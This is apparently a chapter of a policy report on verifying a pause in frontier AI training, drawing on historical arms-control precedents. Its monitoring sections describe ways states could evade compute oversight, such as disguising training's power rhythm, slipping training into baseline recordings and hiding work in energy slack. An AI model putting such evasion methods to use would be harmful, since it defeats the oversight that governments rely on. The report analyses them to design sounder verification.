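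Satellites can find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, but a site with 100 H100s uses no more power than millions of ordinary businesses.

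These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study using public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

How much this matters depends on where the agreement sets its cap on training. The table uses the chip speed assumed in the draft treaty.

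| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Would satellites find it? | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very likely, though a government might manage to disguise it | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless somebody disguised it | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | No | 4 months | 32 years |

A cluster too small for satellites to find could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in less than two weeks. A cap of 10²⁶ would be much easier to enforce, because a cluster that small would need years to exceed it. But the higher cap would allow more dangerous models from the start, and would limit them less as training became more efficient.

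### Watching what the chips do

At a declared site, inspectors already know where the chips are and have to find out what the chips are running. Training, unlike serving customers, makes a data centre's electricity use rise and fall regularly, about once a second. In each training step, thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time, which raises power use, and then exchange their results, which lowers it.

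In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a way to detect the beat that training produces in a datacentre's power use, using a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective of the eight disguises they tried varied the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent.

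A cheat with plenty of chips might accept that drawback. The method also hasn't been tested in a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar pattern can trigger false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling, so inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

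Sensors closer to the chips can detect more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one accelerator. Earlier researchers had taught software to recognise training, but it did worse when operators disguised the training in unfamiliar ways. Kimpson instead recorded the permitted work and had the software flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds.

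The weak point is that inspectors have to record permitted work on the operator's own machines. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training entirely. It still detected undisguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault. The experiment used a single chip and a tiny model, and a frontier cluster would be much more complicated.

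Inspectors might also want to know how much computation a site has done in total. Power is a poor measure of this because the energy needed per operation varies. Suppose the declared work could take anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy. An operator who does it with 1 unit can use the other half-unit for secret work, and the metered total will still fall within the expected range.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work an operator could hide from power monitoring on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the secret work may use a faster, less precise number format. It fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors had the most access, including the ability to rerun the declared work.

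Even that is a lot at a large site. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would be worth about 5,900 of them, enough to break the draft treaty's ban in about two days. It would take more than six months to reach 10²⁶ operations. (This is rough, since newer chips may behave differently.)

### Records that both sides can trust

With hardware attestation, each chip would sign a record of the work it had done. This would be more direct than interpreting power readings, but China would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. A country could alter a chip during design or manufacture in ways that are very hard to find and that no software update can fix. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham, the tamper-resistant equipment and monitoring software needed for attestation also don't exist yet.

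Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. A device would tap every data cable between a data centre and the outside world and turn the traffic into hashes, the short codes that Altmann and Gubrud would use to check drone attacks. Inspectors would receive only the codes, and the operator would keep the data. The inspectors would then choose some codes at random, and the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

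Passive splitters in the optical cables would let each side watch what the other's equipment was sending, so they wouldn't need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device wouldn't stop secret training, but it would make the trained model hard to get out of the building. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive, and the splitters would be useless at an undeclared site. It is also still difficult to rerun AI work exactly.

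If none of this satisfied the inspectors, they would still have Barnett's last resort of switching off the accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable once the chips are in known buildings.

Governments could practise some of these checks before any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing them on exported chips, which would also help the United States enforce its existing export controls. It describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, while audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer would be new.

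### Checking a ban on research

A ban on research would be harder to check than a cap on training. Aaron Scher, who led the drafting of the treaty, lists 28 possible methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The paper cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. A cluster of that size is below the draft treaty's registration threshold, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every one.

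Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster. If all big clusters are monitored, inspectors could look there for unfamiliar methods, as the draft treaty suggests. Software could review most of the code to protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure that it was given the right code and that nobody had manipulated the review.

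Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary spying to detect secret projects. The draft treaty already includes asylum for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher also suggests international search warrants and rewards like those of America's financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it by 90 to 99 per cent.

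Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most of the research. A government might then need only a hidden site and a few trusted staff, which would leave hardly anyone to blow the whistle.

### What else an inspector learns

A government might refuse to open its declared sites even if it had no intention of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. But it must not reveal so much about a country's weaknesses that its rival would gain more by exploiting them, through an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the agreement.

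Suppose a 60 per cent chance of detection would deter China from cheating, and American satellites and spies already provide a 40 per cent chance. Inspections would have to provide the rest. If China could safely open its sites only enough to raise the chance to 50 per cent, there would be no deal, even though both countries would prefer one to a race. If inspection equipment that revealed less let China accept 70 per cent, the two countries could agree on any level between 60 and 70 per cent.

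In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing useful to a rival. However tempting it was to cheat, a country could open its sites enough that inspectors were certain to notice a violation. A deal is therefore difficult partly because inspections can expose other things the country wants to hide, as well as because cheating can be profitable or hard to see.

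How much an inspection reveals depends on how closely inspectors must look and on which other secrets are kept at the same site. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country that has a free press and sites owned by civilian companies with one where the army owns the sites and the government hides much of what it does. Allowing inspections would be riskier for the second country. An American data centre looks more like the first case unless it does classified work.

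Consider​ing a hypothetical site with 100,000 accelerators makes the problem concrete. Most of them run chatbots and other commercial services, while others sort intelligence reports or help military staff plan operations. Chinese inspectors need to know only whether the site is doing a forbidden training run. The table shows what each method would reveal about that, and what else it might reveal.

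| Method | What it helps to establish | What it misses | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most training the site could do | What the chips are running | How much computing power the armed forces could take over in a war |
| Satellite images | Where the large sites are | Small or disguised sites | Little, since a rival can take the pictures anyway |
| A power meter on the main supply | Whether a large, regular training run is under way | Some disguised runs, and much of the total hidden work | When the site is unusually busy |
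| Sensors on each accelerator | Whether a chip is doing undeclared work | Work that the operator slipped into the original recording | Which machines do which jobs |
| Signed records from chips | What each chip has run | Cheating by an altered chip | Whatever the record contains beyond the size of the run |
| Network taps and reruns | Whether results of undeclared work left through the cables | Data that somebody carries out, and undeclared sites | How busy the connections are, and the data itself if the secure facility leaks |
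| Inspectors on site | Whether equipment and wiring match the declaration | Changes after they leave, and much of what software does | The layout, weak points and names of staff |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans and secret projects | Projects that very few people know about | Unrelated secrets that the same people know |

Readings from the power meter could reveal military activity. If American analysts suddenly had far more intelligence to process one night, and commercial traffic hadn't changed, a Chinese inspector who saw power use rise might guess that a military operation was coming. An inspector who learned how the building got its power and cooling would also know how to disable it, which would help a government planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

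The United States could move its intelligence and military work into separate buildings, so that inspections of the commercial site revealed less. But governments could then use the military buildings to cheat. The lower the cap, the more closely inspectors would have to watch them. A military site with 1,000 H100s would need about three years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors might only have to count the chips and check that nobody added more or linked several sites together. The same site could break a cap of 10²⁴ in 12 days, so inspectors would have to monitor the work itself.

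A low cap therefore worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. It would slow AI more if everyone obeyed it, but governments would have to reveal more to show they were obeying.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) that better monitoring can sometimes make a deal less likely. His example is a modest agreement in which the United States and China would announce training runs above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor them, but could continue developing AI.

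To check compliance with the limits, each side would collect data on chips, networks and workloads. AI could help inspectors find a forbidden run in the data, but it could also help them work out how often a company runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is, and how fast the country could mobilise more. Inspectors could also keep the data and learn more from it with future AI. A government that expected this would hand over less data. Its rival would then be less sure that it was complying and ask for more access, which would make the first government more worried about spying.

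No test can settle how much uncertainty about cheating a country should accept, just as seismology could not settle in 1963 how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. Domestic opponents of an agreement can therefore point to any conceivable way of cheating and demand closer checks that they know the other side will refuse.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) finds that monitoring tools that work from outside a country make arms control agreements easier, because they require no new access. Tools that need access can also help if the inspected country can control what they collect and verify that they collect nothing else. Better ways to hide weapons make agreements harder, because inspectors then have to look more closely.

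Daley's main remedy, "filterability", builds on that idea of control. It means designing each check to provide evidence of compliance without revealing other secrets. The country under inspection should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The power meter, for example, could report only whether it had detected the rhythm of training, which would reveal much less than a record of every change in power. The splitters in Cankaya's design suggest how the operator could confirm that nothing else was leaving the meter.

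Daley also wants experts whom both sides trust to test alleged loopholes and publish how serious they are, without explaining how to use them. Both countries should test monitoring equipment together before negotiating, because officials find it harder to change their minds once they have taken a public position. Checks should happen during training, because once somebody has copied the model, it is too late to find a violation. Penalties could start with extra inspections and rise to a loss of market access.

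These measures would slow the spiral of suspicion, but Daley doesn't expect them to end it. Daley also says nobody has shown that filterability would work against a determined state. The argument may be a little too pessimistic about AI. If AI makes ordinary spying much better, a rival will learn many of these secrets with or without an agreement, and inspections will tell it less that is new. The worst case is information that only an inspector could obtain, such as the wiring inside a secure building.

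### How long could a pause hold?

Even accurate monitoring is useless if it detects a violation too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. A breakout is a secret return to forbidden development, and the response window is the time the other country has to act on it before losing its position. If the follower breaks out, the window is the time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

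In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, about 81 per cent of its progress comes from copying the leader. Each month, copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so it helps less as the follower gets closer, and the follower has to rely more on its own, slower research. This supports ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese progress would slow if American companies stopped providing something to copy, but it isn't independent evidence, because Gan took both periods from the AI Futures Project and calculated the rate of copying that would fit them.

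The window is twelve months only at the start of the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of pausing, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months, even though neither country's models have improved.

A pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's model, each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks the pause gets 3.2 points if its rival doesn't respond in time, but only 1 if the rival does, because both then end up racing.

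If the rival has a chance *p* of finding out in time, breaking out is worth an average of 3.2 − 2.2*p* points. Pausing is worth 2.5 points, so breaking out is no better than pausing once *p* reaches about 32 per cent. Monitoring therefore has to provide at least that chance of detection within the window.

The shorter the window, the more often inspectors must make discoveries to keep the same chance of catching a breakout in time. With a window of *w* months, they need to average at least 0.383/*w* discoveries a month while a breakout is under way. Each country loses 27 points multiplied by that rate to monitoring, or about 10.3/*w* points. It gains 1.5 points when both countries pause instead of racing, and it won't accept a loss larger than that gain. The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

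| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring, in points | Is it worth the 1.5-point gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls to its critical length at month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could last through month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a new breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never start cooperating, because they would need a window of 13.8 months, longer than they have even on the first day.

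### What changes the date

Gan chose the points to illustrate the argument, not to measure what Washington or Beijing wants, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. The model is more useful for showing what would lengthen or shorten a pause. If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would last only to month 10.9. If both countries also promised to do the same amount of safety research and could verify it, a pause would be more valuable and could last to month 25.5.

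A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even if it started six months behind. In that case, the countries could never agree to pause at Gan's main monitoring cost. This supports controls on chip exports before a pause, as long as the controls don't leave more of China's chips where inspectors can't find them.

The window also depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, the most that Plan A would allow for chip production. The draft treaty would allow only modest growth, so the window would shrink more slowly. A limit on making new chips would therefore help even if it didn't affect the chips countries already had.

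The leader's threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan replaces the example's risks with the much higher ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first do better to keep waiting than to rejoin the race, so the follower would have no reason to fear discovery. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can then last from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

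In the model, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but anyone who cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. By the same formula, reducing that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. A government that thought a single breakout could be catastrophic might not accept deterrence that relied on its rival calculating the odds correctly.

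The risk seems to lie mostly in hidden sites, because a power meter at a declared site might detect training within a day, and a government that expelled the inspectors would reveal the breach at once. But a breakout at a hidden site would probably be slower than the one in the model, which assumes that the follower uses its normal research programme.

Suppose China secretly used only 5 per cent of its compute, perhaps 100,000 H100s. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China's own research would run at about 22 per cent of its usual speed. If copying were unaffected, the simplest version of Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about 22 months instead of 12. The estimate is rough because copying takes compute too, and China might add chips once the project was close to success. Still, intelligence agencies might have considerably longer to find a secret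 project than in the main example.

### Adding the cost of lost secrets

Gan's monitoring cost covers resources such as equipment and staff, but leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The simplest way to include that harm is to raise the cost of each unit of monitoring. Suppose the harm from secrets revealed by inspections equals a third of the monitoring cost. The cost per unit then rises from 27 to 36 points, the critical window grows to about 9.2 months, and cooperation ends around month 10 instead of month 18.9. If the harm exceeds about three-quarters of the monitoring cost, the pause can't begin.

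Either country can refuse, so the one with more to lose determines how far an agreement can go. That might be China, because its government is more secretive, or the United States, because its armed forces rely more on frontier models in their daily work. If the United States ran its intelligence work in the same buildings as commercial AI, it could lose too much from a pause to agree to one, even if China accepted every inspection.

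Subtracting a penalty for exposed secrets may also understate the problem, because in Coe and Vaynman's account a rival can use what it learns. Suppose inspections taught China how to disable American data centres, and raised the value of an unanswered breakout from 3.2 points to 3.5. A 32 per cent chance of detection would no longer deter it, and inspectors would need a 40 per cent chance. The critical window would again be about 9.2 months. But the extra monitoring might reveal further weaknesses, which would make a breakout even more attractive. This resembles the spiral Daley describes, and past some point more inspections would make cheating more likely.

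Other changes could help sustain the pause. Satellites and spies require no new access, so if they provided half the detection the pause needed, the effect would be much like halving the cost of monitoring. If moving military work out of monitored buildings reduced the cost of lost secrets from a third of the monitoring cost to a fifth, cooperation could last until about month 13 instead of month 10.

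## What earlier attempts to restrain embedded technologies show

Past agreements between states are better evidence of what states will accept than the payoffs in Gan's model. None limited anything quite like AI, but several covered technologies with both military and civilian uses, and one forced the electronics industry to change how it made circuit boards for both armies and civilians.

### Twenty-nine cases

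Vaynman and Volpe graded each of 24 technologies as high or low for distinguishability and for integration. Some technologies changed grade over time, so the grading produced 29 cases.

| Easy to tell military from civilian? | Widely integrated? | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | The superpowers limited long-range missiles and banned nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | States made many agreements, but restricted inspections or did without them |
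| No | No | 6 | States limited nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| No | Yes | 5 | States made one agreement, on biological weapons, which nobody can verify properly |

The bottom row is the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall. It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Five cases is a small sample, and the researchers knew how each had turned out when they graded it. They also count the biological weapons treaty's poor performance as support for their theory, which makes the theory harder to refute.

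They left computing hardware out of the 29 cases and said no international agreement had limited it. That claim overlooks CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Allies that withhold a technology from a rival don't have to inspect the rival, so the dead zone is less of a problem for export controls than for mutual limits.

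An appendix to the study describes Allied inspections of German industry after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. One firm built artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors struggled to tell which machines were for weapons, so they had to keep returning without warning. Germany tolerated the inspections because it had lost the war, but neither the United States nor China would be negotiating an AI treaty as a defeated country.

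### Military value and horror

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that whether states want to limit a weapon depends on how useful it is compared with how horrible it seems. A weapon can seem horrible because it is cruel, kills indiscriminately or makes war more likely. Nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the much greater value of nuclear weapons.

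If states want a limit, its success depends on whether the rule is clear, whether each side can obey it and check that the others do, and how many countries have to join. Before the First World War, European powers banned poison gas, but only when it was delivered by projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the wording allowed. A cap on AI training that did not cover inference would leave a similar gap.

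Rules also fail when obeying them is too dangerous. Maritime law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. A rule that a person must approve every drone attack could fail in the same way wherever an enemy can jam the connection between the drone and its operator.

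Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Lamberth and Scharre think states mostly comply because they fear retaliation in kind. They cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. He concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". This gives reason to doubt that one country's slowdown would inspire another's, although restraint is harder in war than in peacetime.

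By these tests, a limit on frontier training has some advantages. Only two countries would need to agree at first, and a cap on the number of computing operations is a clearer rule than "no AI". Lamberth and Scharre also note that weapons may be easier to ban before armed forces rely on them, and armed forces can't yet rely on a model that doesn't exist. The obstacle is AI's military value, since governments that expect it to decide wars will be reluctant to limit it, even if those expectations are exaggerated.

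The treaties of the industrial age restricted particular weapons, such as gas shells and expanding bullets, and none tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. This precedent favours limiting military uses of AI and leaving development alone. But AI development differs from chemistry, which people could learn without large amounts of rare equipment. Lamberth and Scharre think that a limit on advanced chips could work even if some got through, because a developer needs so many of them to train a leading model.

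### Missiles and satellites

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, so the Americans asked to inspect both programmes. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had become different enough for American analysts to tell them apart from a distance. Space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites, while the United States and the Soviet Union had moved their missiles into underground silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits in the SALT treaties. Other scholars give more credit to better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence reports attributed the change to differences between the rockets.

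Space weapons became harder to restrict as satellites came into wider use. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American officials were confident they would notice a Soviet bomb in orbit. The two countries banned such weapons in 1967. A decade later, satellites guided armies and merchant ships. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration said inspections would reveal too much about American satellites.

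Frontier AI is like missiles in that its largest sites are easy to find. Otherwise it is closer to the rockets of 1964, because developers use the same buildings and chips for training and for commercial services. Companies could separate the two, and a government could require them to. Armies put missiles in silos without needing a treaty, because silos protected the missiles from attack. AI companies, however, have a commercial reason to keep the two uses together, since they can then move chips to whichever is more profitable. The history of satellites suggests that waiting for companies to separate them could make an agreement harder.

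### The test ban

In early 1963, talks on banning all nuclear tests stalled over how many inspections each country would allow a year. An underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They asked for seven visits, and the Soviets offered three.

In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Each side could detect the banned tests without entering the other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out most of their tests after signing.

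Governments could model an AI agreement on the partial test ban by prohibiting only training runs that are too large to hide. Developers would then put more effort into methods that remained legal, such as small experiments and running existing models for longer. The test ban still achieved a lot because fallout was one of the main harms, and underground tests produced much less of it. With AI, the danger comes from the finished model, however its developer made it, so a partial limit would help only to the extent that the legal methods were slower.

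### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but permits peaceful biological work. Vaccine makers, universities and food companies use equipment that could also help to make a weapon. The convention has no standing inspectorate, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme for about twenty years. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, saying that it would endanger American biodefence work and trade secrets without catching cheats.

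Lamberth and Scharre list the ban on biological weapons among the successful ones, partly because a total ban is simple and makes the weapon shameful. Vaynman and Volpe consider it flawed. The two pairs disagree mostly about what counts as success, since states have rarely used biological weapons, but nobody can be sure they have stopped making them.

Vaynman and Volpe's standard matters more for frontier AI, because a secret programme could change the balance of power as soon as it produced a model, before anyone used it as a weapon. AI resembles biology in that private companies do most of the work and the knowledge is widespread. But biological weapons were easier to give up because germs are hard to aim and can infect the army that releases them, and few governments think AI has those drawbacks.

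### How the Pentagon came to require CFC-113

The closest precedent for restraining something that both electronics and defence relied on is the case of CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. In the 1980s, manufacturers commonly used it to wash off flux, the sticky residue left by soldering circuit boards. CFC-113 is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of a group of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

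The American armed forces began requiring CFC-113 before anyone knew that it harmed the ozone layer, and NATO forces adopted it too, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA Seeks Changes in Military's Rules for CFCs* (1989). *Operation Ozone Shield* (Siegel, 1992), a report for an environmental campaign, quotes the Pentagon's finding that the armed forces and their suppliers accounted for nearly half of American use in 1986.

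The requirement spread well beyond weapons. William Parker, then the Pentagon's top environmental official, said in 1988 that American military specifications had become "the de facto world standard" for making electronics. Companies often built their whole product line to military rules in case the Pentagon wanted to buy from them, or because customers took compliance as a sign of quality.

GAO's *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991), an audit for Congress, counted more than 9,000 military specifications and standards that called for such chemicals, most of them indirectly. A contractor that used something else risked having the Pentagon reject its work. The rules could block better methods even when CFCs were not the issue. Kenyon, in *Managing the Transition on a Global Scale*, recalls that engineers at Westinghouse developed an unusually reliable way of soldering advanced military chips,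 but the military didn't adopt it because the flux broke a specification. (Kenyon worked for Du Pont, which made CFC-113.)

### Changing the rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their production of CFCs by 1998. The parties agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. During the same period, the Pentagon was trying to rewrite one standard for soldering electronics.

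| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1987 | The United States and 23 other countries sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | The Pentagon, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and industry form a group to test other solvents |
| January 1989 | The Protocol takes effect, and the Pentagon issues a soldering standard that still requires CFCs |
| September 1989 | The group begins testing alternatives, and eventually finds eight that clean at least as well as CFC-113 |
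| August 1990 | A new standard is ready, but the Navy rewrites it because it has too many detailed requirements |
| February 1991 | The Pentagon publishes a standard that allows alternatives |
| June 1993 | New Pentagon contracts can no longer require the most harmful chemicals without a senior official's approval |

In February 1989 Stephen Andersen, an economist at the EPA, told The Christian Science Monitor that a more flexible specification should be in place within a couple of months, but it took two years. The new standard described how clean a circuit board had to be instead of naming the chemical to clean it with, so a manufacturer could use any method that passed the test. By September 1991 it was still the only one of the 9,000 standards that the Pentagon had revised.

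Congress then passed the law behind the 1993 change rather than wait for the Pentagon to revise the remaining specifications one by one. The Pentagon also listed those specifications so that it could cancel some and revise others. GAO later found that a separate drive to abolish almost all military specifications had largely overtaken this work.

Many companies moved faster than the law required. *Conservation and Recycling Practices for CFC-113 and Methyl Chloroform* (Thome, Allen and colleagues, 1991) lists sixteen large manufacturers that planned to stop using CFC-113 between 1991 and 1997, when the legal deadline was still 2000. The tax on CFC-113 also rose almost every year, which gave them another reason to stop early. IBM's plant in San Jose cut its releases of the chemical from nearly 1.5 million pounds in 1987 to 230,000 pounds in 1989, after switching to methods such as washing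 parts with water.

The replacements were often better. Leo Lambert, who had worked on soldering at Digital Equipment, writes in I-Connect007's *Learning with Leo* that the right mixture of water and detergent cleaned boards better than any earlier solvent. Some manufacturers used fluxes that left so little residue that the boards didn't need cleaning. A task force tested this approach for military electronics by having four factories make 80 boards each. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-Led Government/Industry Task Force Proves Value Of Low-Residue Soldering for Military Electronics* reports that the task force judged these boards as good as those made the old way. The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, estimates that by 1999 conservation and new methods had cut the use of ozone-depleting solvents by about 90 per cent.

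### Where substitutes decided the outcome

The Protocol limited the production and import of these chemicals but not their use. The Pentagon could therefore recycle what it had and build up a reserve for "mission critical" purposes. Each service decided what that meant. In 1989 the Army classed about 1 per cent of its purchases of halon, a fire-fighting gas that the Protocol also covers, as mission critical. The Navy classed about 90 per cent of its halon purchases that way. The Air Force included the CFC-113 it used to make guidance systems for nuclear missiles. After GAO criticised the definition as too vague, the Pentagon limited it to weapon systems.

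Some uses lasted much longer than others. Naval Air Systems Command was still looking for replacements for cleaners based on CFC-113 after production ended in January 1996. Russia's aerospace industry needed even longer, and in 2007 the Protocol's members exempted it because it had no adequate alternative (UN Environment Programme, *Decision XIX/14*). They granted another exemption in 2012, when *Decision XXIV/4* noted a recommendation to speed up the search for alternatives. They renewed it in 2014, noting in *Decision XXVI/3* that Russia was reducing its use of CFC-113 on schedule.

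The table compares these solvents with other chemicals under the Protocol. The details of the American vehicles and helicopters come from the Department of Defense's *History of the Army ODS Reserve* (2020).

| Use | Was there a substitute? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washing circuit boards | Yes, and it was often better | Nearly all manufacturers switched within about ten years |
| Cooling US Army ambulances | Yes, eventually | The Army converted them by 2007 |
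| Russian aerospace | Not an adequate one in 2007 | Russia still had an exemption in 2014 |
| Stopping explosions inside armoured vehicles | Yes, but fitting it to old vehicles costs too much | Newer vehicles use it, and older ones keep halon |
| Putting out fires in helicopter engines | None that suits existing helicopters | The Army expects to need halon until 2050 |

These results depended on whether a workable substitute existed, not just on military importance. Circuit boards are vital to almost every modern weapon, yet the armed forces gave up CFC-113 for most of them because a substitute worked. Helicopters kept halon because they had no such option. The Army originally expected to need halon only until 2020, but it kept extending the lives of its tanks and helicopters.

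If frontier training were paused, the current model would have to substitute for the next one. It would probably be good enough for most military work, but less so for cyber operations, which are closer to the case of the helicopter engines.

Exemptions like those in the Montreal Protocol wouldn't work for frontier AI. Each tonne of halon does limited damage, so the world could let armies keep some and still save the ozone layer. But a single exempt training run could produce exactly the model that a pause was meant to prevent.

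Cheating is also much more tempting with AI, which could help a country win a war in a way that secretly cleaning circuit boards with CFC-113 could not. In the 1980s, military rules held back civilian electronics, so the Pentagon could free much of the industry by changing its requirements. Today the armed forces mostly adopt models that companies built for commercial customers, so changing what the Pentagon buys would do much less to slow frontier AI development.

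### Removing Huawei and ZTE

Removing an embedded technology can be slow and expensive even when substitutes are available. In March 2020 a new US law set up a programme to help small telephone and internet companies remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that the government considered a security risk. Many of these small companies served rural areas and had chosen the equipment because it was cheaper. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung all sold alternatives.

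Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. In July 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, put the reasonable cost at $4.98 billion, so it could promise most companies only about 40 per cent of what they needed. The rules gave each company a year from its first payment to finish the job, but the FCC granted many extensions, partly because of the shortfall. Congress didn't authorise the other $3.08 billion until December 2024, nearly five years after it passed the law.

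The work was also slow because crews had to replace equipment on remote towers while keeping customers' phones working. The Pentagon removed Claude in 220 days, but it was replacing only software. Neither case shows how long it would take to give up advanced AI altogether.

Stopping new purchases was much easier. In 2020 the FCC barred companies from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei and ZTE equipment, and in November 2022 it stopped approving either firm's new equipment for sale in the United States. Neither rule required companies to remove equipment they had already installed. A pause in frontier training would be more like these rules than the removal programme. If governments waited until a dangerous model was in use across hospitals, banks and armed forces, they would face the removal problem instead, on a far larger scale than in a few rural networks.

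## What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have been willing to agree

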